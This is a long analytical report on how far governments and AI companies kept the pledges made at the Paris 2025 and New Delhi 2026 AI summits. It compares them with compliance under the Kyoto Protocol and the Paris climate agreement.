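The US government didn't immediately give a reason for not signing the summit's declaration, Reuters reported. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety and warned against burdensome regulation. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article by AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in The Times that the US wanted no references to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. It adds that many people also suspected that the administration disliked the language about diversity and inclusion.

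If the Times was right, the organisers gave the Americans only part of what they wanted. The leaders left existential risk out of their statement, but they kept the environment in it and put "sustainable" in the title. Whatever the reason for the omission, the United States still didn't sign.

Britain's reasons for not signing were not very specific. A spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said the government agreed with much of the text but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, found it hard to see what the government disagreed with. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street denied Britain was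 following the US. Five months later a minister gave the same explanation, almost word for word, in *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham* (Twycross, 2025).

Britain's complaint was partly fair, because the statement contained little on security. But Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit, and its own institute had co-organised the session on thresholds, which were the kind of harder question it found missing. It could have brought its own proposal to Paris. Refusing to sign also made no legal difference, because the text was a non-binding instrument, or "NBI" in the EU's approval notice. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

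### The new promises

| Promise | Who made it | Announced size | What would show that they kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform for public-interest AI, now the foundation Current AI | Governments, charitable foundations and companies | $400 million at launch, with a goal of $2.5 billion over five years | Published accounts and a list of grants |
| Coalition for environmentally sustainable AI | France, UNEP, the UN's telecommunications agency and partners | Not mainly a spending pledge | Methods or standards that companies actually use |
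| AI investment in France | Private investors; Macron announced it | €109 billion | Data centres and other projects under way |
| AI investment in the EU | Companies and the European Commission | €200 billion, including €150 billion from companies | Spending beyond what investors had already planned |

**Current AI.** The summit's founding members launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to bring public and private efforts closer together and reduce digital divides, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*. The foundation's larger goal is $2.5 billion by about 2030, so being well short of that in late 2026 wouldn't yet count as failure. A better test is whether donors paid the first $400 million and whether the foundation passed it on to projects. Even a complete list of grants wouldn't show whether the money produced what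 the founders wanted, which was AI tools that serve people the market neglects. That will take longer to judge.

**The environmental coalition.** Before the summit, the organisers hoped for commitments to low-carbon energy, research into AI's environmental impact, evaluations that account for it, and new standards. Several of these are promises to measure something, which are easy to keep and fairly easy to check. Cutting AI's energy use would be harder. The summit also celebrated very large investments in new AI infrastructure, which will need a lot of electricity. Because France's electricity is mostly nuclear, building there does less harm to the climate than building in many other countries, but total consumption would still rise.

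The investment totals were by far the largest numbers in Paris, but some of them overlap, so adding them up is misleading. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, by Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, and Chloé Touzet, lists several of them. Its $112 billion for France is Macron's €109 billion in another currency. The €150 billion that European companies promised is part of the €200 billion that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced. Adding the €109 billion, €150 billion and €200 billion gives €459 billion, but the true total is at most €309 billion, and less if some of the French projects also count towards the European figure.

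It's also unclear how much of this money the summit brought in. Campos and Touzet mention OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project and a $137 billion plan from the Bank of China, both from the same few weeks. Investors everywhere were spending heavily on AI, and many of the French projects would probably have gone ahead in some form without a summit. Most of the money Macron announced belonged to other people, who will build if they expect to profit, so completed data centres would be weak evidence that summit promises work. The Seoul pledge on thresholds was very different, because no one stood to make money from keeping it.

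### Whether a broader summit was needed

The organisers maintained that Paris continued the work of the earlier summits. Their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* described the future of AI as a political issue of sovereignty and strategic independence. Its aims included trusted AI "following on from the Bletchley Park and Seoul Summits", along with sharing the benefits widely, guaranteeing independent access to AI resources and building inclusive global governance. At least one signatory, Australia, took the same view. Its government wrote in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* that the Paris text "builds on" the two earlier declarations.

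A summit series that wants many governments to keep coming probably has to discuss what they care about. Most countries have no frontier AI company, and thresholds for models built in California may seem remote to a government worried about jobs, energy or access to computers. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before the 2026 UN dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

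A month before the summit, Claire Dennis and her colleagues at GovAI explained in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that France had invited about 90 countries and planned five tracks, with safety inside the one on trust. They thought this could draw in emerging AI powers such as India and make room for important questions about who benefits from AI, but could also dilute the focus on safety. They wanted companies to update the summit on their frameworks, and thought that locking in the old commitments might matter more than making stronger ones.

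The summit didn't follow that advice. Campos and Touzet write that the programme excluded any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, participating organisations hastily arranged their own presentations in hotels around Paris, and discussion of Bengio's scientific report took place in a back room. The official banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, dismissed existential risk as science fiction. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called the declaration's omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

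These critics work on AI safety or write about it professionally, so a summit about other things was likely to disappoint them. Transformer's claim that Paris ignored the Seoul promises "entirely" is also too strong, since the thresholds session was an official side event. But that session took place in a suburb before the leaders arrived, which is close to what the critics complained about. Their accounts of what was missing from the main programme also agree.

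A broad agenda doesn't explain the omission well. The week had two official summit days, two science days, a cultural weekend and dozens of side events. The organisers could have kept all five tracks and still given the sixteen companies an hour in the main hall to report on their frameworks, and ministers another hour to explain what had become of the thresholds. Ó hÉigeartaigh puts more weight on politics. He thinks many people in the field, himself included, had underestimated how quickly governments were turning towards speeding up AI after the American election.

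The critics disagreed about what to do next. Campos and Touzet liked an earlier proposal to split future summits into two tracks, one on frontier AI for the countries and companies most involved, and one on the public interest for everybody else. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought steering the next summit, in India, back towards Bletchley's goals would be a mistake. He expected that combining extreme risks with economic growth and social harms would produce weak agreements on all of them, and he wanted the security work to continue in separate, smaller channels.

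## New Delhi, 2026: the widest declaration and the newest company commitments

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. Governments from every continent endorsed a declaration, and a group of AI companies made new voluntary promises, due at the next summit. Less than ten months have passed, which is little time to judge the results, but the wording can already be compared with Seoul's, and some of the smaller products exist.

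### What the governments endorsed

The copy of the declaration published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade lists 89 endorsers, including the EU and a UN agricultural fund, and more seem to have joined later. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, gives 92, though its essays differ on whether that includes the EU and the UN fund. All three figures are well above the 61 countries that eventually backed the Paris statement.

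The United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed the declaration. Governments that agree on so little could accept the same text because it commits them to almost nothing. It has seven themes: access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. Under each, the governments state an aim and acknowledge a voluntary product, such as a charter or a shared database. They end by looking forward to "translating these aspirations into concrete actions". The text contains no deadline, no sum of money and no body responsible for following up.

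In the declaration, governments only took note of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, although *The Big Picture* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, describes the charter as "committing nations" to expand affordable access to AI. By April, according to Singh and colleagues, 25 countries and international organisations had endorsed the charter, about a quarter of the number that backed the declaration. The smaller number is probably a better guide to how many governments wanted to do something about access.

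The American endorsement is also less surprising than it looks, because the declaration contained very little for the US to reject. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the summit that the US "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by the think tank Brookings. It's possible, as Brookings suggests, that signing anyway shows some openness to voluntary cooperation.

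### Where safety went

The word "safety" doesn't appear in the declaration. Tejas Bharadwaj, in one of the Carnegie India essays, counted fifteen references to AI safety in the Bletchley text, fourteen in Seoul's and six in the Paris statement. India's working group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared library of testing tools, which became the "Trusted AI Commons". *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the advisory firm DGA Group, includes the new name among several changes that appear to have come from outside pressure. The name changed before the leaders met. A draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already has it and matches the final text almost word for word.

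Counting a word is a crude test, since the governments did recognise the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures", a phrase that could cover the safety frameworks companies promised in Seoul. The stronger evidence is that they didn't mention Bletchley, Seoul or Paris, whereas the leaders in Paris had at least noted the earlier commitments. New Delhi was the first summit after the deadlines for both the companies' frameworks and the governments' risk thresholds had passed, but the governments didn't use the declaration to ask who had kept their commitments.

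### What the companies undertook

On 19 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on stage. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduced two commitments and then read out four, the last two of which repeated parts of the second. He gave no date or measure of success.

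Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. The Asia Group names eleven of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, plus the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. All seven foreign companies had also signed in Seoul and had published a safety framework. None of the eight Seoul signatories that failed to publish one is among the eleven. If the New Delhi promises are kept more often than Seoul's, that may only reflect who signed them.

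In the first commitment, the companies agreed to publish totals and patterns in how people use their systems, without identifying individual users, to help governments see how AI is affecting jobs, skills and productivity. The request is reasonable because the companies hold most of that evidence, while governments have to rely on surveys.

Under the second, the companies agreed to strengthen testing of their systems in under-represented languages and cultural settings, especially in the Global South (mostly poorer countries outside Europe and North America). *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard. It cites a Microsoft Research survey which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test. Translating an English test doesn't solve the problem. Tuberculosis is common in India and much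 rarer in most of the West, so a translated set of medical questions might not test whether a model can answer Indian patients' questions about it.

### The wording beside Seoul's

| Point | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What each company produces | "A safety framework focused on severe risks" | Insights into how people use its AI; stronger testing across languages and cultures |
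| Deadline | The French summit, February 2025 | The next summit, June 2027, for the usage insights; none reported for language testing |
| Required content | Thresholds, the reasons for them, examples, safeguards and a plan for when a model reaches one | None reported; signatories choose their own tools and methods |
| What happens after a bad result | In the extreme, no development or deployment | Nothing reported |
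| How the company reports | To the public, with exceptions for dangerous or secret details; more to home governments | Reports "expected" through existing channels |
| Named outside checker | None | None |

The Seoul column follows the text archived by AGORA, and the New Delhi one follows the accounts by The Asia Group and the press.

The usage commitment repeats the most successful feature of the Seoul promise, a deadline at the next summit. In June 2027 anyone will be able to check whether each company has published, but it will be much harder to judge whether a publication is good enough. A company that left thresholds out of its safety framework had plainly failed to deliver something it had agreed to, whereas one that publishes a single chart of popular uses in its largest market could say it has kept its New Delhi promise. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments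 Framework?*, adds that companies may share the data directly or through international collaborations. If several publish a joint report, outsiders may not be able to tell which ones contributed anything useful.

The language commitment is even looser. "Strengthening" implies a starting point, but the accounts of the text mention none, so a company could meet the commitment by testing in one more language than last year. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that signatories also keep their flexibility over tools and methods. There is a decent argument for this, since many languages still lack good tests and a fixed test would probably be a bad one, but it means nobody can compare the companies' results.

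Neither commitment could force a company to give up a product, as Clause IV of the Seoul text could. They are therefore easier to keep, and they may require little new work from some signatories, though more from others. Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort on Indian languages six months before the summit, according to The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit India pushes for a global AI commons*. Anthropic and OpenAI had also published studies of anonymised usage during 2025.

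The New Delhi commitments improve on Seoul's in one respect, because companies have somewhere to report their progress. The Asia Group writes that they are expected to use channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, under which developers answer common questions the OECD drew up for the G7. This makes reports easier to compare, but each company still writes its own answers. Bhatia and colleagues, who work for civil society groups and universities, called the language commitment "a massive step forward" but worried that it would become a box-checking exercise. They want testers independent of the companies and, where companies do their own testing, regular publication of the detailed results.

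In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that agreed to ten principles for responsible development, which a British foundation had drafted after a meeting with King Charles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The first four had already signed commitments in Seoul and New Delhi, so there are now three sets to check them against.

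### Charters, shared libraries and playbooks

IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the host's own page, listed twelve documents at the end of May 2026, including the declaration and the company commitments. Within about three months, India had therefore published most of the products that governments had noted in February.

| Deliverable | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles on reskilling, and on resilient and efficient AI | Published by May | Done, as documents |
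| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Published; 25 endorsers by April | Done, as a document; effect on access unknown |
| Global AI Impact Commons, a library of successful AI projects | Website launched at the summit | Done; upkeep unknown |
| Trusted AI Commons, a library of testing tools | Framework published by May; library not yet public in late February | Under way when last reported |
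| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Document published by May | Under way; activity unknown |
| Platform on AI for social empowerment | Document on a related alliance published by May | Unknown whether the platform has opened |
| Playbooks on workforce development and on resilient infrastructure | Not on the host's list in May | Unknown |

A project listed here as "unknown" may still be active. Ten months is little time for a network of research institutes to do any research, and work may be under way without public updates.

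The Global AI Impact Commons is the furthest along. Each entry describes an AI project in a standard format, with its results, its partners, and the money and staff it needed, so that officials elsewhere can judge whether to copy it. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courts, which its developers are now piloting in African countries that share India's common-law tradition. In an essay for Carnegie India, Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh think the Commons will need constant curation, a permanent home and steady funding to avoid becoming an unreliable archive. They also suggest including failed projects, which seems a good idea because a government deciding whether to buy a system learns little from a collection of only successes.

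India signed up to voluntary guiding principles that favour "resource-conscious" AI at the same summit where companies promised many new data centres. Adarsh Ranjan, writing in the same collection, cites an estimate that Indian data centres' water use will rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030, with most of the centres in the country's most water-stressed cities. India has no binding sustainability requirements for data centres, so their water use could more than double without the government breaking the principles.

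### The investment announcements

As in Paris, the largest numbers in New Delhi were private investments. Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion in AI and related technology within two years (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The two biggest pledges came from the Indian conglomerates Reliance, with $110 billion over seven years, and Adani, with $100 billion by 2035. They total $210 billion, but neither company promised to spend its share in two years, so Vaishnaw's timing looks doubtful.

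Some of the other commitments repeated earlier ones. Microsoft's $50 billion for the Global South by 2030 included $17.5 billion it had committed to India the year before, and Google restated an existing plan for a $15 billion AI hub. Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office at the time of the summit, which counts as a kept commitment, though the company would presumably have opened it anyway.

Two promises can be checked at the end of 2026. By then, Reliance planned to bring 120 megawatts of data centre capacity into service, and the Indian government aimed to have 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Missing either target would clearly mean the promise was not kept on time, though delays of a few months are not unusual in data centre construction.

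### Access and accountability

India defends the summit by arguing that earlier hosts neglected most of the world. Vaishnaw told reporters that all the participants had accepted the aim of spreading AI resources so that the technology can "reach everyone in society" (The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026)). In July a junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told a UN meeting in Geneva that countries in the Global South must close their capacity gaps before they can take a meaningful part in governing AI (IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026)). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said in October that India isn't building the most advanced models, so adopting AI and managing the consequences is its more immediate concern.

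The imbalance is real. The US and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, by Nolan's figures.

Critics mainly object to the lack of enforcement. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by Konstantinos Komaitis, finds that the declaration has no accountability mechanism and doesn't mention the new UN scientific panel on AI, which could have supplied evidence for such a mechanism. Komaitis concedes that the earlier summits weren't designed to produce binding standards either. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, argue that companies set much of the tone while the organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that risks from child safety to loss of control came up urgently in the corridors but never reached the official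 outcome. Stuart Russell, who had been scathing about Paris, was milder this time, saying, "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign."

India could reasonably answer that a summit on development shouldn't have to be another summit on catastrophic risk. That is a better answer to Brakel than to Komaitis, because promises about access can be as precise as promises about safety. In his New Delhi speech, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global AI fund, and anyone could check whether a government had paid into it. The leaders didn't mention the fund in their declaration, and none of them promised computing time to another country.

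## Climate treaties: Kyoto targets and Paris Agreement plans

Under the Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, developed countries accepted legally binding limits on their emissions. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country chooses its own target and is legally required only to file a plan and report on progress. Every country that stayed in Kyoto eventually met its target, while the large economies as a group are not on track to meet the targets they chose under Paris. Much of Kyoto's success came from events unrelated to climate policy, so this record doesn't make it the better model.

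### How the Kyoto targets worked

The Kyoto Protocol set limits for 38 developed countries and former communist states. Together they agreed to emit about 5% less, on average, from 2008 to 2012 than in 1990. The United States accepted a cut of 7% and Canada one of 6%, while Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 level.

A country didn't have to make the whole cut at home. The accounting went like this:

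1. Each country received a budget of allowances, one for each tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and promised an 8% cut got 460 million allowances, or 92 million for each of the five years.
2. A country with spare allowances could sell them. Countries could also buy credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere, for example through the Clean Development Mechanism, which supported projects in developing countries.
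3. After 2012, each country needed enough allowances and credits to cover everything it had emitted. If the country in the example had emitted 480 million tonnes, it had to buy 20 million.
4. UN staff published a final account for each country and sent it to a Compliance Committee, as UNFCCC's *Final Compilation and Accounting Report for the first commitment period* describes.
5. A country that fell short would lose the missing amount, plus 30%, from its budget in the next period.

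### The countries that met their targets

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) is the most complete check of the results. It uses the final emissions data and the records of trading between countries, which became available at the end of 2015. Of the 36 countries that took part throughout, 27 emitted no more than they had promised. The other nine (Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland) overshot by a total of only about 1% of the average annual emissions that the protocol capped, and all nine complied by covering the difference with purchased allowances and credits.

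Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than they were allowed to. Most of that surplus came from the former communist countries, whose emissions fell steeply when their economies collapsed after 1990. Because the targets were based on 1990 emissions, these countries received allowances for pollution they no longer produced, which critics call "hot air".

| Factor | Billion tonnes a year |
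|---|---|
| Total surplus of the 36 countries | 2.4 |
| Hot air | 2.2 |
| Favourable rules for counting forests and land use | 0.4 |
| Amount by which US and Canadian participation would have cut the surplus | 1.0 |
| Credits from the Clean Development Mechanism | 0.3 |

Shishlov and colleagues conclude that none of these factors alone would have led to collective failure. But removing the hot air and including the United States and Canada would together turn the surplus of 2.4 billion tonnes into a shortfall of about 0.8 billion, assuming the estimates can simply be added.

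The study also doesn't establish how much the protocol achieved, because Shishlov and colleagues didn't estimate the effects of countries' own climate policies or of "carbon leakage", which happens when production moves to a country without an emissions limit. One such policy was the EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005, partly to meet the EU's Kyoto target, and has made power stations and factories pay for some of their emissions ever since. But the 2008 financial crisis also cut emissions across the rich world, independently of climate policy, just as the five-year target period began.

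### The United States and Canada

The list of 36 leaves out two countries that had targets. One was the United States, then the world's largest emitter. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, which had voted 95 to 0 the year before against any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries and none for developing ones. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, and the US target never became binding.

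Canada ratified the protocol, and its emissions then rose well above its limit. In December 2011 its government announced that it would withdraw, which took effect a year later, about two weeks before the five-year commitment period ended. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying in would have meant spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on credits. The protocol let any country withdraw on a year's notice, so Canada left legally and never came before the Compliance Committee for exceeding its limit.

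A simple count of countries is not very informative. Counting both countries as failures would lower the success rate only from 100% to 95%, even though the American target would have required one of the largest cuts.

Canada's exit also showed that the penalty was weak, because losing allowances in the next period deters only countries that plan to take part in it. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created that period took legal effect on its last day, 31 December 2020.

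### Why a high compliance rate can mislead

A year before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explained in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* why perfect compliance might mean very little. They were responding to scholars they called the "managerial" school, who had found that countries generally obey treaties even when nobody enforces them. These scholars concluded that most breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and they favoured openness, technical help and better dispute settlement rather than punishment.

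Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but not the conclusion. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed school orchestras. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse much less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few wrong notes in either district and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music. Governments can make a similar choice because they write the treaties they will later have to obey, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

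One therefore has to know how deep the treaty was, in the same sense as for the AI pledges. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating depth from conditions at signing or from the trend in the years before, and they admit both methods are crude.

They also used a simple model of two countries that each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if it cheats while the other keeps its word. The only deterrent is that the victim will raise its own tariffs for a while. The threat of two periods of higher tariffs is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer punishments, and even permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37%. The model implies that countries unwilling to punish one another can keep only modest promises.

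Their historical evidence is mixed but fairly persuasive. Countries made most of their cuts in ozone-damaging gases under the Montreal Protocol before they ratified it. When governments deepened their trade commitments in the 1990s, they also gave the World Trade Organization quicker and more automatic ways to authorise retaliation. The interwar naval treaty that arms control scholars consider the most ambitious also had the most violations, with Japan, Italy and the United States all building ships over the agreed size.

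They concede that some nuclear and conventional arms treaties from the end of the Cold War required deep cuts without enforcement, though the collapse of the Soviet Union may have made those cuts much easier than they looked. They also acknowledge that their argument "fizzles" if governments seldom have much to gain from cheating, which is hard to measure.

Kyoto fits the argument well. Its targets required nothing of Russia and Ukraine. They required the most of countries whose emissions were growing, such as the United States and Canada, the two that dropped out. Countries in between, such as Japan and Spain, could buy credits to cover a small overshoot. The fit isn't perfect, because the group would have narrowly complied even without the hot air. But a reader who knew only that all 36 countries complied would badly overestimate how much Kyoto required of them.

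The AI companies' record on their Seoul commitments has the same problem on a smaller scale. Of the ten original signatories that published a safety framework on time, three already had one when they signed. When its promise to pause began to look burdensome, Anthropic changed the promise, much as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before it had to pay for missing its target.

### The Paris cycle

The negotiators in Paris gave up on binding limits and relied mostly on openness, which is close to what the managerial school recommends. The agreement works as a repeating cycle:

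1. **A national plan.** Every five years, each country files a plan with an emissions target. According to IISD's *15 of 195 Parties to Paris Agreement Meet Deadline*, from a research institute that follows the talks, each plan must go further than the country's last one and reflect its "highest possible ambition". UNFCCC's *Message to Parties and observers* explains that plans are due nine to twelve months before the relevant yearly meeting, so that UN staff have time to add them up.
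2. **A transparency report.** Every two years, each country reports its emissions and its progress towards its target. The first reports were due by the end of 2024.
3. **A review.** Technical experts check the report, and then other governments can question the country about it in a public session. Neither stage can lead to a penalty.
4. **A global stocktake.** Every five years, governments assess whether the world as a whole is on course. They finished the first stocktake in Dubai in 2023 and agreed there on a transition away from fossil fuels. The stocktake doesn't grade individual countries.
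5. **A new plan.** Each country is supposed to take the stocktake into account in its next plan, and the cycle starts again.

Under the Paris Agreement, a government that sees its neighbours doing more should feel pressure to do more itself, and each round of national plans should be stronger than the last. For that to work, countries have to submit their plans and someone has to read them.

### Plans due on the same day as the Seoul frameworks

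Countries' climate plans for 2035 were due on 10 February 2025, the day the AI summit opened in Paris and the deadline for the companies' safety frameworks. Almost every country missed the deadline. Dunne (2025), in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, counted 13 plans from 195 parties and calculated that the late countries produce 83% of global emissions. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, in *Almost all nations miss UN deadline for new climate targets* (2025), found only ten in the UN's database. IISD later named fifteen. The counts probably differ because some plans reached the database later than others.

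| Date | Countries that had filed a new plan | Share of global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | 10 to 15 | About 17% |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | Not given |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 | About 78% |
| August 2026 | 154 | 71%, without the United States |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | Not given |

The September figure comes from the UNFCCC's message and the December figure from the UN's development agency, UNDP. The August figure is from a UN synthesis reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, and the latest is from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the COP31 talks in Antalya. The totals count countries rather than documents because the EU files a single plan for its 27 members.

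Ten of the original sixteen AI company signatories (63%) published a framework by their deadline, while only 5% to 8% of countries met theirs. Even without the three companies that had a framework before Seoul, seven of the remaining thirteen published on time.

The comparison favors the companies, though. They were a small group of mostly rich firms that had volunteered nine months earlier to write a document about their own products. Nearly every country belongs to the Paris Agreement, including very poor ones, and a national climate plan involves energy, transport, farming and usually disputes between ministries. Comparing the companies with large, rich governments might be fairer, but those governments did badly too. Only seven members of the G20 group of large economies had filed a plan by the end of September 2025, according to *Carbon Dioxide Removal in the G20 Pledges Limited and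 Lacking Credibility* (2026), from the University of Oxford's Smith School.

Countries tend to file their Paris Agreement plans late, but most do file. By November 2026, about 86% of those still in the agreement had done so. The number of Seoul signatories with a safety framework seems to have stayed at twelve of twenty, or 60%, after their deadline passed, and the companies that missed it seem to have felt no further pressure to publish.

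Countries most likely filed their plans because the UN kept asking for them. It has a public register, publishes a yearly report that adds up the plans, and holds a summit where a government without one has to explain itself. UNDP recorded a surge of 53 filings in November 2025, the month of the COP30 summit in Brazil. The AI summit in Paris could have put similar pressure on the companies, but its organisers left the frameworks off the programme, and the next host didn't ask about them either. Countries also have a legal duty to file, which the companies did not have, so the UN's pressure doesn't fully explain why countries filed.

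### Whether the plans got stronger

Most of the 2035 climate plans are weak. Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute, looked at six of the plans submitted on time and found that only Britain's proposed domestic action in line with holding warming to 1.5°C. Later in 2025, NewClimate Institute's *Climate Action Tracker's mid-year check on 2035 climate plans* reported that none of the countries it tracks had strengthened their 2030 targets. *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (International Energy Agency, 2026) concluded that the new plans imply no faster yearly cuts than the old ones.

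UNEP found in 2025 that a few G20 members had set targets weaker than what their existing policies would achieve, according to GreentechLead's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*. These countries could weaken their policies and still meet their targets. UNEP therefore gives two figures for how far the G20 is from its 2030 targets. The gap is 2 billion tonnes a year on a simple count, and up to 4 billion after adjusting for countries that will easily beat their targets and so offset other countries' shortfalls.

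### Transparency reports

Countries took the reporting duty more seriously than many people expected. By mid-November 2026, 140 countries, about 72% of the agreement's members, had filed their first transparency report, according to the draft text from Antalya. Experts had finished 112 reviews, and 80 countries had reached the public stage. But the first reports were due by the end of 2024, so the more than fifty countries that had not filed were nearly two years late. The second round is due on 31 December 2026.

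In *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* (October 2026), the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability judged the first round a solid start. It found that the expert reviews were constructive but that the public stage drew much less attention from governments and campaigners than the negotiators had hoped. That is a serious weakness because the system depends on embarrassment, and governments have little to fear from a session that few people watch.

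The reports are still useful to outsiders. In *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time*, Elliott and two colleagues at the World Resources Institute (2026) used them to check whether large economies were on course for their 2030 targets, and called the results "sobering". Nobody could check in the same way whether AI companies follow their safety frameworks, because the companies don't regularly report, in a common format, how they apply them.

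### The $100 billion goal

Developed countries made the best-known climate finance promise at the 2009 Copenhagen summit. They said that by 2020 they would mobilise $100 billion a year to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. The OECD, which keeps the tally for donor governments, counted about $83 billion for 2020, $90 billion for 2021 and $116 billion for 2022, so donors met the goal two years late.

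Even that is disputed, because much of the money was lent and the tally counts loans at face value. Critics such as the charity Oxfam argue the real help was far smaller, since poor countries must repay the loans.

Unlike most summit pledges, the $100 billion promise was easy to check and had a deadline, but it was collective. Nobody had assigned each donor a share, so when the total fell short, each could blame the others. The ministers who promised shared risk thresholds in Seoul were in much the same position, because 27 governments were jointly responsible and none was individually accountable.

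At the Baku summit in 2024, governments set a new climate finance goal of $300 billion a year by 2035. Two years later in Antalya, many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance, and governments did not decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation, according to *COP31* (2026) by Carbon Brief, a specialist climate publication.

### Warming before and after Paris

Diplomats in Antalya drafted a pact acknowledging that "the Paris Agreement is working". Before the agreement, some projections had put warming at more than 4°C, and countries' plans, if carried out in full, would now limit it to about 2.6°C. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the pact that contained this statement, but their complaint was that it said too little about fossil fuels and finance.

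The comparison in the draft is generous in two ways. The 4°C figure comes from the high end of earlier projections, and the 2.6°C figure assumes that every government keeps its pledges. Estimates based on current policies are slightly higher. Climate Action Tracker, an independent group of researchers, projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), and UNEP projects 2.8°C. Both are still far below 4°C, so the outlook has clearly improved since 2015, but people disagree about how much of the improvement the Paris Agreement caused.

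Defenders of the Paris Agreement can point to slower growth in global emissions, which averaged 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Before Paris, the UN expected emissions to rise by 20% to 48% by 2035, according to GreentechLead's *UNFCCC report shows global emissions could fall 12% by 2035*, but the plans countries have now submitted imply a fall. UNEP also sees evidence that climate policies affect emissions, in a summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

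Sceptics can point to UNEP's observation, in the same summary, that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Solar panels were already getting cheaper before 2015, largely because of German subsidies and Chinese factories, and a country that builds a solar farm because it is the cheapest option would probably have built it without an agreement. The pandemic also pulled down the average growth rate after 2016. But many of the governments that supported clean energy had promised climate action at earlier summits, so summits may have helped make the panels cheap.

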